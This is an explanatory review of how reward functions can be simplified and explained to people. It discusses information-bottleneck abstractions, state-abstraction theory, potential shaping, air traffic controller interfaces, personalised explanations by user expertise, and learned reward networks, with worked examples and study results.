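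People should also rarely find the best path by guessing. A five-by-five grid has 70 different nine-square paths between opposite corners. If the colour task had the same layout, a random guess would find a single best path only once in 70 attempts. The odds would improve if several paths were equally good, or if the best path followed an obvious route, such as along the edge.

The researchers also saw some evidence that continuous rewards suit abstraction better than discontinuous ones. Distortion was more closely related to feature ranking in the Manhattan grid than in the random grid, and slightly more so under the continuous colour reward.

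The idea is appealing, but the evidence for it is limited. The two colour correlations, −0.47 and −0.40, are too close to distinguish with 45 people. The difference between the grids is larger, but the Manhattan grid has only seven distinct rewards and the random grid has 25, so a map with up to eight groups can capture every reward in the Manhattan grid but not in the random one. A stronger correlation also means only that people's scores follow an abstraction's distortion more closely, not that the abstraction works better.

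Continuity may matter more for workload. The program identified each square only by a number and had no information about which squares were adjacent. In the Manhattan grid, squares with similar rewards are close together anyway, but in the random grid they are scattered. The complexity measure doesn't capture this difference. For eight cells in a row, a map with four low cells followed by four high ones has a complexity of 1 bit, and so does a map that alternates between low and high, even though it has seven boundaries to remember instead of one. This could be why workload rose more consistently with complexity in the random grid, although the difference between the two correlations may be chance.

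### Limits of the method

The program needs the true reward function to find good groups, which Sanneman and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters less when an agent explains the reward function it is acting on, because the agent already has it. It matters a lot when nobody can write the reward function down, or when users disagree about what the reward should be. An abstraction that summarises the designer's priorities efficiently may merge things that a particular user cares about.

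The program also needs data on how often each state occurs. Suppose the agent in the eight-cell example spends 99% of its time in the cells worth 4 and 5. With two groups, separating the 5s from everything else now gives the lowest distortion, about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the low and high halves. But the cells worth 0 and 1 then share a group with the 4s, and that group's average is about 3.9, so a reader would have no warning about the worst cells. A designer who cares about rare accidents should give those states extra weight or keep them in their own group.

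Both experiments had far fewer states than a real robot would face. The exact method starts from a list of all possible states, which grows very quickly as features are added. Four features with ten possible values each make 10,000 states, and twenty such features make 10²⁰. Sanneman and colleagues expect approximate methods based on neural networks to help. *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023) reports that networks can learn groupings at different levels of complexity, and that people could pick the right level for a new task by looking at pictures of the groups. That study didn't test whether the groups explained a reward function.

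In these experiments, the program merged individual squares or colours into regions on a map, and a colour key was enough to label them. It didn't merge named features with weights, such as the rescue robot's victims and medical kits. A group of such features might have low distortion but no natural name. For example, "victims and low fuel use" could be a good group by that measure and still make a bad explanation.

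Sanneman and colleagues also warn that workload may not change linearly with an explanation's complexity. An explanation that is too simple might take more work to understand, as seems to have happened in Kulesza and colleagues' music study. A linear fit can't reveal such a turning point, so a designer shouldn't assume that removing another bit of information will always reduce workload.

The experiments also did not compare experts with novices. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and nobody could have known the rewards of the squares and colours from experience. In the calculation, five groups of equal size always count as 2.32 bits, whoever the reader is. But a rescue coordinator who already thinks in terms of those five groups might find them easier to use than two unfamiliar ones.

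## How do the domain and the task change which abstraction works?

The information bottleneck calculation also leaves out what else a reader is doing and what they want to find out. Either of these, or the kind of world the agent acts in, can change which abstraction suits the reader.

### Four kinds of complexity

Sanneman and Shah proposed four dimensions of domain complexity in 2021, when they were planning their comparison of explanations. The table illustrates each dimension with the rescue robot.

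| Axis | Simple case | Complex case | Did their later experiments vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Four features | Forty features | Yes |
| Feature | Number of victims reached | Output of a neural network | Not as a separate variable |
| Environment | Open field | Building with collapsing floors | Not as a separate variable |
| Situation | The person only reads the explanation | The person also directs a second team | Yes, as the number of simultaneous tasks |

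Their main hypothesis, that demonstrations of behaviour would overtake lists of features in complex domains, concerned the first three axes.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, direct information stayed effective however many features the reward had, so the predicted effect doesn't seem to have occurred as rewards grew more complex. The hypothesis could still hold for unreadable features, since adding readable ones only makes a list longer.

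The environment axis probably matters a lot. Muslimani and colleagues' participants often misjudged even a very short reward function, and shortening it further wouldn't have helped them. The grid and colour experiments also varied whether the reward changes gradually or abruptly from one state to the next, which none of the four axes covers.

### More tasks and more agents

In a series of experiments for her thesis, Sanneman varied the number of features in the reward function, the number of tasks a person had to do at once while receiving the explanation, and the number of agents sharing the work.

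The thesis abstract states that abstractions must suit the domain, the context and the user, but it doesn't report a separate result for each. It therefore doesn't show that abstractions helped more as people took on more tasks, which we would expect if abstractions help mainly by saving attention. It also doesn't identify which abstractions failed or for whom, so designers can't learn from it how to choose one.

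People rated scenarios with more agents more positively. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated plans. For example, if one rescue robot looks for victims and another carries kits, each needs only a line of explanation. A single robot that does both is harder to explain because it has to trade one task off against the other.

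These were ratings, though, and people may not be able to supervise a plan they like. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses *neglect tolerance* to work out how many robots one person can manage. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far.

Suppose each robot works well alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. One person can look after four, because visiting the other three takes exactly 60 seconds. If every visit also involves reading a 10-second explanation, the limit falls to three. So the time spent reading explanations can reduce the number of robots one person can look after, unless the explanations save at least that much time.

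### What does the reader have to do?

Sanneman and colleagues draw on a standard account of *situation awareness*, which divides it into noticing what is relevant in a scene, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. People also need reward functions explained for different purposes. Some want to predict how much reward the agent will earn, some want to predict what it will do, and others want to find out whether its priorities are wrong.

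The first two aims can require different abstractions. In this invented example, two abstractions estimate the reward for three actions the rescue robot could take.

| Option | True reward | Abstraction A | Abstraction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two victims | 20 | 26 | 18.5 |
| Deliver three kits | 18 | 24 | 19.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Abstraction A is off by 6 every time, so its average squared error is 36, while B's is 1.5. B is better for estimating a mission's score, but A is better for predicting where the robot is about to go, because B wrongly puts the kits first.

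When the task is to correct an agent, an abstraction can hide the error. Merging victims and kits into "help given" produced a weight of 8 when the true weights were 10 and 6. A robot that had wrongly learned 8 for both would get the same explanation. The abstraction would describe the faulty robot without distortion, but a coordinator who wanted victims to come first would see nothing to correct.

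So an abstraction meant for correction should keep features separate if the person might weight them differently from the agent, even if the agent currently weights them equally. Nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are, but an agent that learned its weights from people can often estimate which weights are uncertain, as the coffee robot did when it named a feature it needed to learn more about. A designer also usually knows which mistakes would be dangerous.

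The right abstraction also depends on the task when researchers simplify state descriptions for machines. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) is about using data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. It introduces conditions for ignoring parts of the state in this task, because most earlier work set conditions for learning the best policy.

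### When does merging leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The theory of *state abstraction* has exact results for the second aim, foreseeing behaviour. It deals with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states, takes actions and collects rewards. A central quantity is the *Q-value* of an action in a state, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

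Li, Walsh and Littman brought the existing methods together in 2006. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the result as five rules for when a program may merge two states. From the strictest to the loosest, the states must share:

1. the same rewards for each action and the same chances of moving to each merged group;
2. the same value for each action under every policy;
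3. the same Q-value for each action;
4. the same best action, with the same Q-value;
5. the same best action.

Under each of the first four rules, a best policy for the merged states is also a best policy for the original ones, but the fifth rule doesn't guarantee this.

The fifth rule can fail even though it requires exactly the thing one wants to preserve. Suppose a robot stands in a hallway. Going left gives a reward of -1 and leads to a room where going forward gives 10. Going right gives 0 and leads to a room where going forward gives 2. The left route totals 9 and the right route 2. Going forward is best in both rooms, so the fifth rule allows a program to merge them. Going forward in the merged room gives the average reward, 6, which makes the left route appear to total 5 and the right route 6, so the planner wrongly turns right.

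An explanation can therefore merge more states when it describes behaviour than when it describes rewards. "It goes left, then forward" is accurate even if the listener can't tell the two rooms apart, but a listener who tries to work out the behaviour from the merged rewards will get it wrong. Demonstrations and policy summaries avoid this problem because they leave the planning to the agent.

Walsh and colleagues use a small grid to show how much the choice of rule matters. A state consists of the agent's horizontal and vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes only the colour and another changes only the counter, and both waste reward. The colour action loses more reward for some colours than for others, so the third rule keeps the colour and both coordinates. The fourth rule ignores actions that are never worth taking, so it keeps only the coordinates. The fifth keeps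 only the horizontal position, and planning with it gives a worse policy.

If the colour and the counter each have ten possible values, each grid position has 100 versions. The third rule reduces these to ten and the fourth to one. Someone who wants to predict the agent's route can safely ignore the colour, but an abstraction that leaves it out removes the information needed to check whether the designer set the colour costs correctly.

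A reward abstraction usually groups states by immediate reward alone, which none of these rules does. Two empty corridors may both have a reward of zero even though one leads to a victim and the other to a dead end. Designers who generate their groups automatically may also find it hard to check what the groups preserve. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that most approximate and adaptive methods lack the theoretical tools to analyse whether an abstraction preserves the best policy, especially when a program learns the abstraction.

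### How much can an approximate merge cost?

Exact matches are rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relax the third rule. They merge two states if the Q-values of every action differ by no more than a small amount, ε. They prove that an agent which plans with the merged states loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about the future. With γ at 0.95, a reward counts 5% less for each step the agent has to wait. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the most an agent could ever earn is 1/(1 − γ), or 20.

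The proof follows an error as it grows, and ε = 0.01 makes a convenient example:

1. Merging introduces an error of up to 0.01 at each step of planning. Added up over all future steps, with later ones counting less, the estimate of an action's value can be off by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.
2. The agent may overrate the action it picks by 0.2 and underrate the best one by 0.2, so a single choice can cost 0.4.
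3. It may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up those losses in the same way gives 0.4/0.05 = 8.

A loss of 8 out of 20 is large for a difference of 0.01, and at ε = 0.025 the bound reaches 20, so it no longer guarantees anything. But this is the worst case, in which every error pushes the agent the wrong way.

Readers of an explanation are often better off than this agent. People in the grid experiment, for example, could still see where every square was. If such a reader's estimate of the reward is off by at most 0.01 per step, they misjudge any complete plan by at most 0.2, and the plan they think is best can fall short of the actual best by at most 0.4. The first and second steps of the proof still apply in a similar form, but the third does not. This is a good reason to overlay an abstraction on the actual scene, so that the person loses detail about the rewards but not the layout.

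How much better than the worst case an abstraction does depends on the domain. In a grid called Upworld, with ten rows and four columns, the agent can move left, right or up and earns reward only at the top. Every square in a row has the same Q-values, so Abel and colleagues can merge the 40 squares into ten groups, one per row, without losing any reward. A much wider grid with ten rows would still need only ten groups.

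In Upworld, the three aims also require different information. A person can predict the agent's next move by knowing only that it goes up. To predict how soon it will earn a reward, they also need to know its row. If the designer had meant to reward only the top right corner, the person would need to know that all four top squares give the same reward to notice the mistake.

In a taxi simulation, where the agent must pick up passengers and take them to their destinations, performance held steady until ε was about 0.025 and then fell sharply. According to Abel and colleagues, it fell because the agent earns nothing once the merged states lack something it needs to reach its goal. In a randomly generated domain with 100 states, performance declined gradually, because many other policies were nearly as good as the best one.

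Average error is therefore a much poorer guide in domains with a goal. If an explanation of the taxi merged "passenger waiting" with "passenger on board", it might have a low average error and still make the agent's route incomprehensible. Before simplifying further, a designer could identify the facts the agent needs to reach its goal and keep them in the explanation.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

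Merging always risks losing information, but a designer can sometimes make a reward function easier to read without changing the behaviour it favours, because many different reward functions can favour the same behaviour.

The simplest case is scale. A rescue robot with weights of 20, 12, −4 and −6 acts exactly like one with 10, 6, −2 and −3. *Potential shaping* is less obvious. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. If h(s) is the potential of state s, and s′ is the state the agent moves to, the new reward is

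R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The potential works like height on a hill, where the agent gains reward for climbing and loses the same amount for coming down. Whatever path it takes, these gains and losses cancel out, except for an amount that depends on where it started. The agent can't change its starting point, so the ranking of its options stays the same.

A robot moves along a corridor of squares A, B and C that ends at a goal. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the moves from A to the goal earn −1, −1 and 9. With potentials of 0, 3 and 6 for the squares, 0 for the goal and no discounting, the same moves earn 2, 2 and 3, and every backward move earns −4. The total from A is 7 with or without the potentials, or 5 if the robot steps back from B to A once on its way.

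A person who saw only the second version might reasonably conclude that the designer wanted to reward progress and punish retreat, when the designer only wanted the robot to arrive quickly. The average squared difference between the two versions over the three forward moves is 18, yet the robot behaves identically. Distortion can therefore be large even when nothing relevant to behaviour has changed. The difference does matter to someone predicting scores, because from B the robot scores 8 under the first version and 5 under the second.

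Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this freedom to make reward functions easier to read. Their program searches for potentials that minimise a measure of how hard the reward function is to understand. One measure favours *sparse* rewards, which are near zero almost everywhere, so the reader has few places to check. The other favours *smooth* rewards, which change little from one step to the next, so the reader can follow a trend. Neither measure captures everything that makes a reward readable, so they suggest producing several versions and letting the user choose.

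The method only needs to calculate the reward for any given move, so it works even if a neural network produces that reward. In a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarded square, Jenner and Gleave altered the reward with three kinds of shaping, including a random one, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It also largely recovered a non-sparse reward for following a diagonal path.

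The grid's reward functions were harder to understand, even after simplification, when a program had learned them from demonstrations or from comparisons between paths. The results were better for a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley, although some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave argue that this noise is probably an error in what the program learned, since the method had cleaned up disguised versions of the true reward. If so, an abstraction that averaged the noise away would hide evidence of the error from someone checking the agent. However, Jenner and Gleave judged the results from plots and didn't test whether other people understood the agent better.

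This approach also works well for corrections. If someone looking at the simple version of the corridor adds a penalty of 5 for entering C, the designer can add the same penalty to the version the robot uses, and both versions will still lead to the same behaviour. Copying a move's whole value across doesn't work, because the same move has different values in the two versions.

Some rewards are equivalent only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot falls on one in ten attempts to cross a bridge. A penalty of 50 for each fall and a penalty of 5 for each attempt both average 5 per attempt, so they lead to the same choices. If someone repairs the bridge and the robot falls only once in a hundred attempts, the penalty for falling averages 0.5 per attempt, while the penalty for attempting is still 5. Anyone who might move the robot to another building needs the penalty for falling.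 Rewards that differ only by potential shaping stay equivalent when the environment changes, but Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so two agents trained on equivalent rewards may still behave differently.

### How much time does the reader have?

Even a well-chosen abstraction is useless if users can't read it in time to act on it. In *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) designed explanations around reading time for air traffic controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. The controllers use an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should land on and take off from a single runway.

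*Construal level theory* comes from psychology. It holds that people think about distant things in general terms and about near things in concrete detail, whether the distance is in time, in space or between people. McDermott and Folds applied it to military information systems in 2022, with six levels of detail that ranged from a main claim, readable in about 10 seconds, to all the data, which would take over an hour. Venditti and colleagues shortened the times and, after early sessions with controllers, cut the levels to four:

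| Level | What the controller sees | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The suggested change and its main reason | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data that led to the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for use after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

Each level includes the one before it. Controllers hover over an aircraft's number for the short reason and click on it for more, so in heavy traffic they can stop at the second level and read the rest when it is quieter. The designers tried several ways to explain an aircraft's place in the order and chose the simplest, the time it should use the runway.

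The reading times are design targets, and the early sessions used only rough prototypes, so the design is better evidence of what controllers asked for than of what improves their work. The design also explains individual decisions, so a controller could learn every reason for every change without being told the assistant's underlying objective, which is to finish using the runway as early as possible.

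The theory fits the design rather loosely. A plane about to land is very near, which should call for concrete detail, but the controller has only seconds to read. The second level meets both demands by showing an expected runway time, which is concrete and short. It saves reading time by leaving information out, rather than merging it as the rescue robot's "help given" does. Under time pressure, a designer may do better to show one precise fact that is enough for the immediate decision than to summarise the whole reward function.

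## How does the user's expertise change which abstraction works?

Readers have to supply whatever a short explanation leaves out. An air traffic controller who sees an expected runway time already knows why two aircraft can't land at once, while a visitor to the control room might not understand the number. How far a designer can simplify a reward function therefore depends partly on who will read the result. Expertise can mean knowing a lot about the work, about AI or about one particular machine.

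### Three kinds of expertise

*Domain knowledge* is knowledge of the work itself. A rescue coordinator may already think in terms of "help given" and "losses", so a designer can use those groups without defining them at length.

*AI knowledge* helps users read the explanation. A programmer who has never seen a rescue can still make sense of a table of weights, a decision tree or a few lines of code.

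The third kind is *practice with the agent*. Someone who has worked beside the rescue robot for six months may know nothing about AI but can often tell when it will turn back to avoid damage.

One kind of expertise can't always replace another. A coordinator with thirty years' experience can't know how this robot weighs a victim against a medical kit, because an engineer or a learning program chose the weights. Someone with AI knowledge can't know the weights without seeing them either, and may still misjudge what they will lead to after seeing them, as the experienced participants in Muslimani and colleagues' study showed.

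### Working out what a user doesn't know

People's questions reveal something about what they know. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) used this to fit explanations of a robot's plan to the person asking. They developed the method, HELM, further in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021).

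HELM starts from the robot's *planning model*. This lists the facts that can be true or false, the actions available, the facts that each action requires and changes, the starting situation and the goal. The method treats a less expert user's understanding as the same model with some facts missing, and it produces an explanation in five steps:

1. The designer lists the facts that a user might not know about. Each combination of missing facts gives one possible user model.
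2. The user suggests a different plan and asks why the robot isn't following it.
3. The program rules out every user model in which the suggested plan would fail, on the assumption that someone who knew about the problem wouldn't have suggested the plan.
4. The program takes the simplest of the remaining models and looks for the cheapest set of facts that would make the suggested plan fail there.
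5. It tells the user about those facts and the actions they affect.

The possible user models form a *lattice*, a network in which each step up removes one fact. The robot's full model is at the bottom, and the models of the least informed users are at the top.

### A lattice with two missing facts

Suppose the rescue robot's battery is low and the victim is in a locked room. The robot plans to recharge, unlock the room and drive in. A user might know about the battery, the lock, both or neither, which gives four possible models. The table shows whether two alternative plans would succeed in each.

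| What the user knows about | Drive straight in | Unlock the room and drive in |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The lock only | Fails | Succeeds |
| The battery only | Fails | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

If someone asks why the robot doesn't drive straight in, only the first model remains. Either fact would answer the question, so the program picks the one that requires fewer changes to the user's understanding. Suppose this is the fact about the lock.

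If someone asks why the robot doesn't just unlock the room and drive in, the first two models remain possible. This person probably knows about the lock, but the program doesn't have to determine whether they do, because mentioning the battery makes the plan fail in both models. Mentioning the lock wouldn't make it fail in either.

This works because adding facts to a model can reveal obstacles but can't remove them. A plan that fails in a simple model therefore fails in every more detailed one, and an answer that is good enough for the least informed user is good enough for anyone else who might have asked.

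In HELM, an expert's answer can be as short as a novice's but concern a finer point. For a Mars rover that returns to base before observing a sandstorm, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest telling a mission control operator that the rover has to drop off its samples first. An engineer, who knows more, might prefer a different single fact, that a certain type of motor needs recalibrating every 20 miles.

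Short answers can also prolong the conversation. After learning about the lock, the first person in the example might well ask the second person's question next. But short answers can greatly reduce how much needs explaining. In computer tests with a simulated rover and 12 removable facts, answering one question took an average of 3.6 changes to the user's model, while explaining all 12 facts would have taken about 169.

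Both the number of facts in an answer and how technical they are can make it hard to understand. In a 2018 demonstration, a robot putting away groceries needed a person's help to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice who asked why the robot didn't finish the job alone was told that it couldn't reach. An expert who suggested a particular way to grip the jar was told that gripping it low down would make the arm hit the table. The later version of HELM lets designers penalize technical facts like the one about the grip, so that the program tries simpler ones first.

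HELM's estimate of the user depends on the assumption in the third step, which can be wrong. An expert may know about the lock but forget it for a moment, or may wrongly believe that it is broken. Sreedharan and colleagues show that HELM can still find facts that make the suggested plan fail when the user holds false beliefs, provided it treats every fact in the model as one the user might have wrong. But it can then no longer estimate how much the user knows, so it may repeat things they already know.

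The 2021 paper also includes an experiment in which 28 students played a version of the puzzle game Sokoban. They had to push a box to a target after turning on a switch, but nobody told them what each action required. When they tried an impossible move, half saw an explanation based on the full model. The other half saw a simplified model built around a reason the move had failed, with more facts added if they kept failing.

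The students with simplified explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 seconds for the others. Their workload averaged 8.4 on a 20-point scale, compared with 10.1, mostly because of lower mental demand. Sreedharan and colleagues report these averages without a significance test, and with 14 people in each group, even a fairly large difference could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't compare experts with novices. It offers some support for leaving out irrelevant detail, but it doesn't show that HELM can estimate how much a person knows.

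### From plans to rewards

HELM simplifies a model of what an agent can do rather than a model of its goals, and this difference affects the method's main shortcut.

The rescue robot's reward function has weights of 10 for each victim reached, 6 for each kit delivered, −2 for each unit of fuel and −3 for each unit of damage. The robot plans to reach two victims, which will cause three units of damage. A user asks why it doesn't deliver three kits instead, which would use six units of fuel. At first, the user values each unit of help at 8, whether it is a victim or a kit, and doesn't know about fuel or damage. The table shows how the two plans compare as the user learns more.

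| What the user knows | Two victims | Three kits |
|---|---|---|
| All help is worth 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Victims are worth 10 and kits 6 | 20 | 18 |
| The same, plus damage | 11 | 18 |
| The same, plus damage and fuel | 11 | 6 |

The separate weights are enough to satisfy this user. But someone who already knew about the damage would have asked the same question, and after the same answer they would still prefer the kits, by 18 to 11. A detail about rewards can count for or against a plan, so an answer that satisfies the least informed user may not satisfy a better informed one.

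Sreedharan and colleagues deal with a similar problem in an extension for plans that succeed but cost too much. The robot announces the true cost of its own plan. In the simplified model, each action has the lowest cost it could have in any of the situations the model merges. Adding detail can then only raise the apparent cost of the user's alternative.

For the rescue robot, this would mean announcing the true score of 11 and valuing all help at the best case of 10 per unit. The three kits would start at 30. Learning either the separate weights or about the fuel would reduce that to 18, but only learning both would reduce it to 6 and settle the question. HELM's fast search method adds one fact at a time, so it doesn't carry over to costs, where some facts work only in combination. Best-case values are also poor estimates. A reader who values every kit at 10 is wrong by 4 each time.

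A bigger difference is that a question about rewards may express a disagreement. A user who suggests driving through a locked door must be missing information, because the door stops the robot whatever the user wants. But a user who suggests delivering the kits may know all the reward weights and think they are wrong. HELM would treat this user as a novice and supply more detail, even though the weights may be what needs correcting.

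### Do experts want more detail or less?

Experts may be able to handle more detail than novices because they group it into familiar units. But they may also need less, because they already know much of what an explanation contains, and reading it again distracts them from the task.

Research on teaching offers a lot of evidence for the second prediction. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews studies in which teaching techniques that worked very well for beginners stopped working for more experienced learners, or even harmed them. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (Kalyuga) relates this to what learners know about the particular subject. Strong guidance reduces the load on a beginner's working memory, but it may burden learners who don't need it.

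Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with a lot did better with less support, by about 0.43. This pattern was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

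Many comparisons of experts and novices are weakened because the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as age or motivation. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, pointed out that nobody had tested the expertise reversal effect for instructional explanations by creating the difference in expertise experimentally.

It is also unclear which version of a reward explanation counts as "more support". A list of forty weights contains more information than five groups, but the groups give more guidance because someone has already organised the material. Experts might prefer the raw list if they do better with less guidance, or the groups without any definitions if they do better with less to read. The teaching research doesn't settle this. One explanation that Learning & the Brain gives for the effect is that experts have working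 memory to spare, so extra information may help them find new ideas. That is also consistent with experts preferring the raw list.

### When explanations slow experts down

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations during a shared task. Thirty people built a house in the video game *Minecraft* with a robot that gathered materials and made tools but couldn't build. Each person built the house three times, once with no explanation, once with a short phrase describing what the robot was doing, such as "Chop Birch Wood", and once with a decision tree showing how the robot chose its actions.

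Every participant had played *Minecraft* for at least 20 hours. They first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters. The researchers therefore labelled the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display showed both the robot's choices and its guesses about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so the explanations distracted them without telling them much.

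This is good evidence against giving experts more detail, at least while they are busy. The two groups had opposite results, which is more convincing than if one group had benefited and the other had shown no clear effect. But the samples were small, and the researchers divided people into groups after seeing their building times.

The tree gave novices no advantage while they were building, but it was the better explanation for people who only watched. In a separate experiment, 48 people watched recordings of the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand the robot's decisions, but the tree helped more, and only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the robot would do next.

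People's opinions of the robot would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use. Both experts and novices rated the robot as more intelligent with the tree than with no explanation, even though the tree didn't help novices build faster and explanations slowed experts down.

### A study that found no effect of expertise

Zhou's (2023) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming expertise levels*, tested whether experts can handle more detail. Earlier research had found that expert gamers tend to have better attention and cognitive ability, so Zhou expected more detailed explanations to improve experts' performance, trust and satisfaction, and shorter ones to do the same for beginners.

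The 42 participants worked with a software agent to search for victims in a simulated disaster. In the short version, the agent described the situation and made a suggestion. For example, it reported finding a large rock and suggested that they remove it together. In the detailed version, it also said whether it could do the job alone, how many seconds they would save by working together, and what it would do next. Every participant used both versions.

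Zhou classified 14 people as beginners, 16 as intermediate players and 12 as experts, based on their gaming habits and practice-round scores. Expertise didn't significantly change how extra detail affected workload, performance, satisfaction or trust, though trust came closest (p = 0.084). People who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations.

The result is only weak evidence against either prediction. Detecting a difference in an effect between two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in everyone. The groups may also not have differed much in relevant knowledge, since the correlation between how often people played games and their total score was only 0.20. People can't learn from other games how long this agent takes to move a rock, so the extra sentences were probably as new to the experts as to the beginners.

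The participants' preferences seem to offer more support for the first prediction, but the figures conflict. None of the beginners preferred the detailed version, while Zhou reports that 50% of intermediate players and 58% of experts did. Those percentages would mean that 15 people, more than a third of all participants, preferred it, but the thesis also gives the overall share as one sixth. Twelve of the 28 people who explained their preference gave reasons unrelated to the explanations, such as that one agent seemed to move faster.

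### AI knowledge and the format of an explanation

A user's knowledge of AI may affect the best format for an explanation more than the best amount of detail. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) compared four ways to explain the same driving policy: a decision tree, text generated from the tree, a simplified version of that text, and a program of if-else statements. The 231 participants watched short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and predicted its next moves, first without an explanation and then with one.

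People made significantly more correct predictions with the tree than with either text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, so their ratings again didn't match their performance.

The less computer science experience people had, the better the simplified text did relative to the tree and the program, on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Inexperienced people may still have done no better with the text than with the tree. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them doubt their first answer. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

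Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so the estimates for experienced people come from a small group. Still, the four formats described the same policy, which makes this a cleaner test than one that changes both format and content. A designer could reasonably present the same reward abstraction as a table of weights to an engineer and as a few plain sentences to a rescue coordinator, but the study gives no reason to use different groups of features for them.

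Participants spent about 18 minutes on the whole survey, and Tambwekar and Gombolay note that people might come to prefer a different format after using it for longer. None of these studies followed people over weeks of work with the same agent, so they offer little evidence about the third kind of expertise.

### How much of this applies to reward abstractions?

Sanneman concluded in her thesis that abstractions should suit the user. The studies above make that more believable, but they tested explanations of plans, decisions and policies. None had participants learn a reward function from an abstraction.

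The finding that experts need less explanation transfers least easily to reward functions. In the *Minecraft* study, a skilled player could guess what a helpful robot would do by thinking about what the house still needed. The weights in a reward function are harder to guess because they are facts about the agent. A coordinator already knows that victims need medical help, but still needs to be told how much more the robot values a victim than a kit. Only practice with the robot could make that information redundant, and even then the coordinator might know how it behaves in familiar situations but not why.

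Domain experts may need some of this detail more than novices do, because a coordinator with firm views about victims and kits may assume that the robot's priorities match those views. A novice without such views has fewer assumptions to correct, but is also less likely to notice if the robot's priorities are wrong.

The experts in the *Minecraft* study were also trying to finish building a house quickly. They might have benefited from the decision tree if they had been checking the robot's policy before the game started.

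A direct test would give coordinators and laypeople the same reward function, either as a full list of weights or as a few groups. If experts handle detail by grouping it, the full list should add less to the coordinators' workload than to the laypeople's. Researchers could also define the groups for half of the readers. If experts need less information, the definitions should help the laypeople but slow the coordinators down. Both predictions could be right, because the coordinators already know the definitions but not the weights.

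## Can learned reward functions without readable features be abstracted?

Rescue coordinators can judge a weight on victims because they know what a victim is. A reward function learned by a neural network may have no such recognisable features. The network computes a reward from raw data, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of arithmetic, so a designer has no list of features to merge. In the Atari video game experiments in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), each input to the network consisted of 28,224 pixel values.

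Usually nobody can write down the true reward function. A designer can compare a summary with the network on a sample of states, but this only shows whether the summary describes the network, which may itself have learned the wrong reward function.

Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict an agent's reward from images of a small grid before and after each move. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in the top left or bottom right corner, and 0 otherwise. The training rewards were all correct, but the network learned a different rule. Its output was about 1 whenever no goal block was visible, because an agent that reaches the block covers it.

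The researchers mapped which pixels affected the output most, then edited images to test their guess. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. The output was close to 0 when they added a second block, even though the agent was standing on the first.

If the grid also contained an object that destroyed every goal block, this network would reward the agent for going to that object instead of the goal. The natural summary of the network, "It rewards reaching the goal", is almost perfectly accurate in the original grid but would be wrong in this one.

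Researchers have tried making the learned reward readable from the start, fitting a readable copy to it afterwards, and showing people examples instead of a summary.

### Learning the reward as a tree

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) replaces the neural network with a decision tree. Each question in the tree compares one measurement with a threshold, such as whether an aircraft is below an altitude of 50. The answers assign each state to a region, and all states in a region have the same reward.

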